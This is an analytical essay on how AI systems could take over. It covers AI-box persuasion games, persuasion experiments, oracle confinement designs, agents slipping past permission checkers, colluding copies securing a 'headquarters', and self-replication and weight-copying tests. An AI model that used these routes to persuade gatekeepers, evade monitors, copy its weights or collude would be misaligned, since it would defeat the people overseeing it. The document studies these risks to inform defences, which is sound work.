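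Grace accepts much of this. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, so they may be better placed than the comparison with a lone genius implies. She also imagines AI systems that own nothing and cannot vote but speak so persuasively that people are constantly at risk of handing them power.

According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They would therefore not accept a thought experiment that begins by assuming a superintelligence. One side argues that safeguards would fail against a superintelligence, while the other recommends safeguards for the systems it expects people to build, so both could be right.

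In the book's story about Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developer, a superhuman system gets past one obstacle after another. Kraus points out that people could make many of those obstacles harder to overcome. Better security would make it harder to steal the weights, and cheap language models could read a system's outputs and emails for signs of a plot. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some with reason to oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents could collude with one another and leave people out. Kraus thinks alignment might be easier than that, and need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. The disagreement about access has become one about motive, because how well AI systems work as a safeguard depends on their alignment.

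### From digital to physical power

None of the three starting points gives the system a factory, a laboratory or an army. Even a system with free use of its developer's data centre controls only computers, and it depends on people to supply electricity and replace broken parts. Any takeover scenario from these starting points must therefore include a way for the system to gain physical power or to get people to use such power for it.

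*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, examines an extreme version of this problem. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI system would want to kill everyone and examined whether it could do so by any of three means.

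*Nuclear war.* The team considered a government deliberately giving AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and an AI taking control without authorisation. None led to extinction. Even if a system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and widely spread for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.

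An engineered pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, but the system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether extinction by this route was likely, but did not rule it out.

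*Deliberate heating of the planet.* Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable, which carbon dioxide could not do. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, calls this a "true extinction threat" and a possible falsification of the hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

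Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need all four of the following to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- integration with key cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing.

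Vermeer describes all four as capabilities, but in this report's terms the first is a motive and the second is mostly access. The third combines skill with equipment, because running a power grid without people takes robots as well as knowledge. In the pathogen scenario, the plan would fail because too few people would be left to maintain the infrastructure that AI now depends on. That infrastructure would almost certainly shut down before the system could hunt for survivors.

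The RAND study is about extinction, which is harder to achieve than takeover, so it should not be read as an estimate of takeover risk. A system that wanted permanent control would not need to find the last island community. It could also keep people alive to run the power stations, which would spare it from having to maintain them without humans, and after winning it could take its time replacing those people. However, it would have to overcome the resistance of living people permanently, which the RAND team did not study. For takeover, the four requirements are useful mainly as a list of things a scenario should account for.

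Yudkowsky and Soares could also reply that the team examined only means of destruction that people already know about. MIRI thinks predicting the details of a takeover is fairly hopeless, partly because a superintelligence would favour plans that nobody foresees. Instead, it offers algae as a proof of concept. Algae are in effect solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day, so physics permits such machines. A system that could design its own would soon have as much physical equipment as it wanted, so MIRI expects any period in which a superintelligence needs humans to be brief.

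Algae show that tiny self-copying factories are possible, but not how many failed experiments it would take to turn a computer design into a working one. Evolution needed a great many. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need few failures, because it would simulate much of the work, design in wide margins for error and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could greatly speed up research but doubts they would make the task easy, especially for a system only moderately superhuman. Until such factories worked, the system would depend on human laboratories, workers and suppliers, any of whom might notice something odd about the orders.

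A system could also skip this step if people gave it control of physical equipment. In one scenario in another RAND report, AI already controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. MIRI expects economic pressure to push the world in that direction.

### The level at which they would agree

Grace thinks that a group of AI systems slightly more capable together than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that a group as capable as a million present-day human civilisations probably could. The second group's capability is well above what Bostrom requires for a superpower, so Grace and Yudkowsky would agree that a poor starting position is unlikely to prevent it from taking over. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably still dispute that the idea of such a system is coherent.

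Even this agreement assumes some access. A million civilisations' worth of thinking needs computers to run on, and the owners of those computers can refuse to run it. Capability on that scale also depends partly on how many copies are working and whether they can pool their results, so a system with a share of its developer's compute starts much closer to it than a single copy answering one person's questions.

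The disagreement lies within the enormous range between Grace's two points, and it is partly about how much power a given amount of intelligence gives a system. Yudkowsky thinks a system modestly more intelligent than the best humans might already be able to earn money, recruit helpers and improve further. Grace expects such a system to make substantial progress on one research problem and otherwise to depend on whatever role people allow it. Neither has a measurement to settle this, because nobody has built such a system and tested what it can do.

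Current systems don't settle the question either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 international report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly, which are planning autonomously over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The list treats gaining access as a skill like the others, but a system needs that skill only to the extent that nobody has already given it the access.

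The other part of the disagreement is about how quickly AI systems will become more capable. Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to be a point of no return, and does not see why they expect one. Grace knows of no strong reason to expect very fast growth in capability around the human level. If AI systems spend decades in the middle range, most of the systems that could attempt a takeover will be ones for which access matters, and people will have time to learn how to restrict it. If they pass through that range in a few months, the same restrictions will protect people only for those months.

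## Starting from a chat interface

A chat interface gives a system about as little access as a useful system can have. The system affects the world only when somebody acts on its text, so anyone describing a takeover that starts from a chat interface has to explain who that person is and why they would help.

The system might persuade a person with authority, such as an employee who could connect it to the internet. It might also influence the public, if it can slightly shift the opinions of millions of users. Or it might write code or produce designs that people use without checking them properly, which would require their trust but no persuasion.

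### The AI-box games

The best-known evidence about the person with authority to release an AI is a bet that Yudkowsky won by playing the AI. In 2002, he was arguing with people who thought programmers could safely keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware, connected to them only by a text link. He claimed that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks both faster and better than a human, could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. They answered that once they had decided not to release it, they could not imagine anything it could say that would change their minds. He offered to test this with himself as the AI.

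Two players talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can let it out. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release the AI, so tricking him into typing the words does not count. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper can resist however he likes, even by flatly refusing, but has to stay in the conversation. If he runs a test on the imaginary system, the AI player decides what the test shows. Yudkowsky wrote these rules down only after the second game. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he followed the AI player's rules both times.

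Nathan Russell played gatekeeper in March 2002 and would have received $10 for keeping the AI in. David McFadzean played in July and would have received $20. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later described three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail. He won the first of these games, lost the next two and stopped playing.

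The rules let the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky argues that people who read a transcript would say the argument would never have worked on them, and would keep believing that no argument could. He may well be right, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. A player might release an imaginary AI partly because nothing real depends on it, which would not be true of an employee guarding a real one.

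The three wins came from only five games. Even if the gatekeepers had been selected at random, an exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 15% to about 95%. The results are also weak evidence that larger sums made the later gatekeepers more determined. If the stakes made no difference, there would still be a 3 in 10 chance of finding both low-stakes games among the three wins. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

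The games count against the claim that nobody who has firmly resolved to refuse could be persuaded by text. They also give some support to the argument that if a person can occasionally do this in an evening, a much more persuasive system with months to try would presumably succeed more often. However, we can't use the games to estimate how much more often.

The rules also leave out the most obvious precaution, which is to require several gatekeepers to agree. Yudkowsky lists a committee of gatekeepers as a variant others might try. If three people each had a 60% chance of giving in, and decided independently, all three would give in about 22% of the time. The figure would be higher if the same arguments tended to work on all of them. The rules handicap the AI player too. A real system might win over a night janitor with a phone, or get the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a dangerous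 machine, but neither counts as a win under the rules.

A public chatbot faces a further difficulty, because hardly anyone it talks to is a gatekeeper. A customer convinced that the model deserved its freedom could not release it, because the weights stay in the developer's data centre.

### How persuasive current systems are

Researchers have since measured persuasion on a far larger scale, though not with gatekeepers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI system that argued for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner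 was human, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The researchers tried to give the human side a good chance. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics by vote. The most persuasive person in each group won £1,000, except in the group of random members of the public.

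| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift against the control group, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
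| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI systems from four developers | An instruction to persuade by giving information | About 12.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance. AI systems were also better than people at persuading participants who began by opposing a proposal. After talking to an AI, 48% of these participants supported the proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

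The fourth experiment used real money. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI system competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems write. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held an AI to the debaters' pace and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate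 claims did.

This suggests that slowing down the channel might help people guard a powerful system. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so a slow channel is only a partial defence, and it may not work at all against a system that persuades by some other means.

### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

These results come from people who had little reason to resist. A participant who changes her mind about a policy loses nothing, and the donation came out of a bonus she had just received. An employee who gives an AI system forbidden access risks her job and perhaps prosecution. Her employer may also have warned her that the system could try to manipulate her, whereas the participants did not know they might be talking to a machine.

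We can also infer very little from an average shift of 13 points about how many people would do something drastic, because it could consist entirely of mild opponents becoming mild supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated even for ordinary political behaviour, and they gave the fundraising AI different instructions for that reason.

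The persuasive effects faded over time. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers followed up with the participants. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Someone needs to be convinced only briefly to break a rule once, but an AI would have to persuade an accomplice repeatedly to keep a secret for a year.

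Other differences suggest that the study may understate how persuasive an AI system could be. Participants had only a quarter of an hour with an unfamiliar system, whereas an employee might talk to the same assistant every working day, come to rely on it and tell it a good deal about herself. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect. A system looking for one accomplice would also need to persuade only the most susceptible person with the right access, not the average person. The experiments therefore make it hard to dismiss persuasion as a route to power, but they do not show how likely the acquisition premise is to be true.

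### Influencing many users slightly

A system that cannot find such an accomplice may still have a large audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and small shifts in votes can decide a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the reach of online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so the number of conversations may matter more than how convincing each one is.

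Even if an AI system swung an election, power would go to human politicians, who have their own aims. To benefit, the system would have to move opinion towards something that increased its own access, such as looser rules on deployment, and legislators would then have to act on it. The main political worry in the study is that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could decide which positions their models argue for, and gain influence over everyone who uses them.

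Researchers can also fairly easily find a slant that appears in millions of conversations, by asking a model the same question a thousand times and counting the answers. The system could avoid detection by slanting its answers only for selected users, but then it would give up most of its audience. Users are less likely to notice the slant. In the persuasion experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt the partner had lied or made things up.

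Users have already pressured a developer to bring back a chat model. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model known for trying to please its users, from ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers after users pushed back hard. OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative ideation to other models. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that would still be hundreds of thousands of people.

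Some of them organised. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) describes a global coalition of users and developers and accuses OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". A petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), called on the company to open-source the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reports that other users tried to build their own substitutes. OpenAI's support page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company still removed the model from ChatGPT on the announced date, but kept it available through the API, the interface that programmers use.

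The users had delayed the model's withdrawal by about six months. There is no sign that GPT-4o was trying to bring this about, and it need not have been, because people can become attached to a model just by liking the way it writes. The case is still relevant to the survival premise, because a misaligned system might stay in service longer if its users are fond of it, whatever its motives. But OpenAI kept the power to withdraw the model and eventually used it. Publishing the weights, as the petition requested, would have removed that power, because a developer cannot recall published weights.

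### Code and designs that people use unchecked

A chat system can write a program even though it cannot run one. If a user runs it on her computer, the program inherits her access, which matters far more on a machine that administers a hospital's network than on an ordinary laptop.

This route avoids most of the difficulties of persuasion because the user, like Alice in the argument about useful channels, need not break any rules. A gatekeeper who is on guard against arguments for release may not suspect a spreadsheet macro. Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game in which the AI could also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a "Trojan Horse gift", as judged by a third party, but he left it to others to try.

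How far a system could get by this route depends on how well people check its output. Programmers can read code, test it and run it in a sandbox before using it, and a second AI system can look for hidden functions. Designs for drugs or machines are harder to check. People also tend to check less carefully after a long run of good results, so a system that was waiting for an opportunity would have good reason to provide them.

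The system is also at a serious disadvantage because it gets no information about what its code did unless the user reports the results, so it has to plan for a computer it cannot inspect. If the code calls the model through the API and carries out the replies, this disadvantage disappears, but then the user has built an agent and the system is no longer confined to text.

### Sealing the system or shortening its answers

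If text is dangerous, a developer could block it altogether. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this approach the "leakproof singularity". Its builders would create advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape, and study it there before deciding whether to let it affect ours. He concludes that a leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. A useful system must affect us somehow, as Yudkowsky and Soares also argue. Even watching it gives us information that may influence what we do next, including whether we give the system more access.

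Chalmers adds that information must not leak in either. A superintelligence that had read human writing could model our psychology and work out how to get its observers to release it. Today's chat models fail this condition from the start because developers train them on enormous amounts of human text. Although his argument rules out perfect isolation for a useful system, Chalmers still thinks imperfect confinement is worthwhile in the early stages, when systems are only somewhat more capable than people and observers can learn from watching them.

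A less drastic idea is to keep the conversation but limit the answers. *AI box question*, a forum post, suggests letting people say anything to a superintelligence while it can reply only from a short list, such as "Yes", "No" and "Maybe". Researchers call a system that only answers questions an *oracle*. An earlier paper, *Thinking inside the box*, found that even oracles present considerable challenges.

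Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turn the short list into a formal design. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible output that would lead to its release. If it can choose freely, it will pick that output. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle must choose from a list that its designers believe contains no such output. One way to build the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. A choice among five answers conveys at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, while a 294-word message in ordinary English conveys more than a thousand, assuming roughly one bit per letter.

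One reply on the forum is that nobody has explained how to save the world with such a restricted system. Another is that the debate is out of date, because people are eager to give AI systems full access to the web. The first reply is mostly right about invention, since an oracle that can say only yes or no cannot provide the formula for a new drug. But it can still help people choose among options they already have. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a funder with a list of research projects. The funder backs the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

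Short answers can also do harm if powerful people act on them, so limiting the number of bits an oracle can output does not remove this risk. For example, if an oracle names the share most likely to rise, investors may rush to buy it and cause the rise. Armstrong and O'Rorke say the worst questions are ones where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

Their other design deals with this by changing what the oracle gains from its answer. Occasionally and at random, the operators hide the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. Call this event *E*. The oracle's reward is

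*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if *E* occurs and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a score that is highest, on average, when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Whenever people do read the answer, the reward is zero whatever it says, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

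They tested this with a small neural network and 26 imaginary companies. If the network's forecast was published, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would make if its forecasts stayed unpublished, and it was consistently wrong about what they made after publication. An oracle that chose its forecast to come true once published would have forecast 10.5, because publishing that number would have made the profit 10.5.

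For a single question, restricting the oracle to a list of harmless answers protects people whatever the oracle wants. The hidden-answer scheme works only if the oracle cares only about its reward, which comes close to assuming that the motive premise is false. The scheme also works only for questions that an automatic system can mark.

### Getting everything through people

A chat interface is the weakest channel to the outside world that a takeover scenario can start from. The system cannot choose its users or begin a conversation, and it learns what happened afterwards only if somebody tells it. It can get money, passwords or servers only from people who already have them, and someone who can provide one of these usually cannot provide the others. To survive, a system that cannot copy its own weights needs an employee to copy them, or enough support from users and staff that nobody switches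 it off.

The system may also have to do all this without remembering any of it. If a chat product starts each conversation afresh, a plan that takes weeks has to be stored outside the model, for example in a user's notes or in old transcripts that she pastes back in. Separate conversations might still contribute to one plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two oracles could collude by giving answers that are harmless alone but dangerous together. If each oracle chooses from 32 answers that are safe alone, there are 1,024 possible pairs, and some of them may not be safe. They propose settling the reward for one answer completely before asking the next question, and making sure that the oracle's goal concerns only the answer it is giving now.

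*Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (Häggström, 2018) examines the case with the least memory, which the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed. The system answers only yes or no, and its operators reset it after every answer. Häggström thinks it might in principle still smuggle out a dangerous message. Whether it could in practice is unclear, and depends on whether it can hide that its answers are dishonest. Ordinary chat systems have a much easier task, since each conversation can run to thousands of words.

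Having many users helps such a system less than it might seem to. If it made the same improper request in a million conversations and one person in 100,000 agreed, it would gain ten helpers, probably with no way to put them in touch with one another. Any of the other 999,990 people could publish the transcript. A more careful system would ask only the people most likely to agree, but it would have to recognise them from what they typed in a single conversation.

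## Starting as a publicly deployed agent

An agent with access to a user's mailbox can send an email itself, whereas a chat system has to find a user who will send it.

An agent's tools remove some of the chat system's other handicaps too. An agent that can browse the web can find out what happened after it acted, and one that can write files can leave itself notes, so a plan can extend beyond a single conversation. Some agents can also spend money. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classified more than a thousand publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let a system carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, as well as read and analyse data. The report relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check whether the tools worked as advertised.

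Most commercial agents run on a closed model, whose weights stay in the developer's data centre. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a language model normally cannot read its own weights, and a customer's agent is especially far from being able to. An agent can therefore have complete control of a customer's laptop but none over the computers that run its model. Other people can also take away the access it has. The customer can change a password, a bank can freeze an account, and the developer can close the customer's account or retire the model.

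### What customers let agents do

How much a public agent can do without asking depends largely on its user. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, at first asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people who had used it fewer than 50 times let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that they had stopped checking every step and were watching for trouble instead. That is plausible, but an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, so it helps only if the user notices the problem in time.

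Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% of the actions seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, so supervision was least common where an agent had the most room to do something unexpected. Claude made these classifications from records that did not show any checks made elsewhere.

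A person who approves an action may not have read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. In an experiment, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

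An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures imply that 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both the tester and the checker. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The results also come from a post promoting the checker, which replaced user approval as the default on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026.

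These figures make *g*, the probability that someone grants the position a scenario assumes, fairly high for an unsupervised agent on a programmer's machine. Such an agent now has to get past the checker. Inside Anthropic, the checker stopped an agent that tried to set up full administrative control when its user had asked for read-only access to billing. But the safety organisation Apollo Research wrote attacks designed to fool the checker, and the checker missed 7% of them even after improvements.

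If a misaligned agent could find attacks that good, and each attempt were independent, it would have about an even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row, which limits the agent's chance of getting through before then to about 20%. The user then makes the next decision, and may or may not look more carefully than usual.

### Strength in numbers

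One agent with roughly human abilities is not much of a threat to humanity, however freely its customer lets it act. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a large population of them would be a threat. He imagines systems that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and assumes for the sake of argument that they work together against humanity. He thinks they could win, even without being superintelligent, because there could be so many of them.

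His figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, on assumptions under which human-level AI arrives around 2036. They count computing in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP every second. The computing that went into training could therefore run one copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is

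10¹⁶ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸ years,

or roughly 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion, of which it is about 6%. It also offers an answer to Grace's point that an exceptional mind added little to the hundred thousand people of the Manhattan Project, since 300 million copies would be three thousand times that workforce.

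The population size depends entirely on the ratio of the compute used for training to the compute needed to run a copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate without changing the training compute would cut the population to about 32 million. But he notes that her central assumptions together would give a larger population than his, which means they must raise the training compute by more than a factor of ten. The number of copies running at once also depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run about 300 million copies. If it took four months, the machines must be three times as fast, and they could run about 950 million.

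Karnofsky expects the population to grow from there. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

The arithmetic shows how many copies the developer could run, but somebody has to decide to run them. The headline figure makes this easy to miss, though his appendix says openly that people do most of the work of making AI systems numerous, because it is profitable. That is a reasonable expectation, but people would be running the copies to do particular jobs, such as a customer's accounts, which would not give them permission to plan a revolution. A takeover would depend on how much effort the copies could divert without anyone noticing. If each of 300 million copies could divert 1% of its time, together they would have the equivalent of 3 million full-time workers, or the workforce of thirty Manhattan Projects.

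They would also have to combine that effort. Agents that work for different customers have the same weights but do not automatically share what they learn, so they would need a way to find each other and agree on a plan. Karnofsky says only that AI systems could, for example, open email accounts and write to each other. A monitor could read any of these messages.

He considers what would happen if people were more cautious and gave human-level AI only a tiny part of the world's computing power. He argues that the unused computers would then be a danger, because a single system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and earn the money to rent more. This version of the scenario no longer requires people to run a huge population of AIs, but it does require a system that can copy itself, which an agent on a closed model ordinarily cannot do.

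### Somewhere safe from shutdown

Even hundreds of millions of AI systems would run on servers that people can switch off. Karnofsky writes that if the systems' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The systems would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", property they control where they could run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment.

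He describes several ways AI systems could get a headquarters. Human allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, which would make the site hard for the authorities to recognise. Systems that had found security holes in a company's servers could appear to be working for the company while using the machines for themselves. If people had already put AI systems in charge of drones and other weapons, the systems might defend a piece of territory. Once a headquarters was strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

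A publicly deployed agent could begin only some takeover strategies. It can write to possible allies and may be able to pay them. To fake its work on a company's servers, it would first have to get into them, whereas a system deployed inside the company would already have access. An ally could rent a warehouse full of computers as a headquarters, but the agent couldn't run there unless it got its weights onto those machines.

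According to one published critique, Karnofsky's scenario neglects geopolitics. Long before human-level AI arrived, the United States and China would be competing fiercely for chips, raw materials and research, and each might see the other's lead as a near-existential threat. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ FLOP would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output, so a government would probably help to pay and would want a say in how the system was used. It might prefer to use the system for weapons, mining and surveillance rather than the scientific research and financial trading that Karnofsky has in mind. According to the critique, it is also doubtful that anyone could usefully manage hundreds of millions of new workers within a year, though a takeover might not need so many.

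Rivalry between states could make a takeover easier in some ways. Governments afraid of sabotage might put their AI research in fortified sites with their own power supplies, which an AI could use as a headquarters. A country that was behind would also be under pressure to skip safety work. These are good reasons to change Karnofsky's story, but it would then no longer start with a publicly deployed agent, because a system in a fortified laboratory has a position that a government chose to give it.

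### Why the weights matter

An agent that runs on a closed model cannot leave its developer's computers, because all its thinking happens there. It may have programs running elsewhere, money in accounts and people who believe they work for it, but if the developer stops the model, nothing is left to direct them.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, evade shutdown and cope with new problems. METR (2024) describes a chain of events in which such agents go rogue and cause harm. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent with access to its weights is harder to stop because people would have to disable every independent copy, whereas a closed model can be stopped through its developer. The paper concludes that a rogue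 frontier system would have to steal its weights or recreate them, though it also mentions the possibility of substituting another model.

| Way to keep going | What it requires | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the developer's service through other accounts | Money, and accounts that the developer does not connect with the agent | The same model, for as long as the developer offers it |
| Copy the weights out | A way into the developer's data centre, and suitable hardware elsewhere | An exact copy |
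| Train a successor | A great deal of compute | A new model with part of the old one's knowledge |
| Install an open-weight model | Hardware able to run it | A different and usually weaker model |

Buying the service is the easiest option for a public agent, but every request then passes through the computers of the company most able to stop it. Copying the weights out would solve this problem completely, but the agent would have to break into a well-guarded data centre from outside and then find somewhere to run a very large model. Hintze thinks people could easily detect the covert spread of a current large model because it needs so much storage and computing power, although better hardware and algorithms may change this.

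Hintze also tested whether a model could reproduce without reading its own weights, by writing a program that trains its offspring. Five of nine leading models succeeded, and their offspring could reproduce in turn. But these offspring were tiny. The first one he studied had about 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and could do nothing except reproduce. When a small general-purpose language model taught a successor, it passed on the instructions for reproducing almost exactly but only part of its knowledge. Hintze concludes that this kind of replication is currently out of reach for large models, both technically and economically.

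A system that trains or installs a different model also risks creating a successor that may not have the same goals. An exact copy of the weights has the same dispositions as the original, but a misaligned system that hands its plans to another model faces its own alignment problem, because it has to make sure that model will carry them out. In experiments by Air and colleagues, the largest open-weight model refused to take part in 77 of 124 first attempts. That obstacle may not last, since others can retrain an open model to stop refusing, as the UK AI Security Institute notes.

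### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute has separately tested some of the skills involved: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, setting up copies on that compute and keeping them running. On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

This is a large improvement in about two years, but the institute judged that the models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests are simplified versions of real tasks, and a real system would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If it needed four steps and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worst at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. A public agent's starting position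 helps least with these later steps, because customers give it accounts and payment details but rarely a machine where another model could run permanently.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research later tested a whole sequence. They told each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. The closed models could not copy their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, an open-weight model.

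| Model acting as the agent | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
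| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The improvement within each family of closed models took less than a year. For these models, the experiment tested whether one model could install another, not whether a model could copy itself. It therefore supports the idea that a closed model could install a substitute, but it did not test the theft of a closed model's weights. The Qwen results are closer to a test of self-replication. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction at the start.

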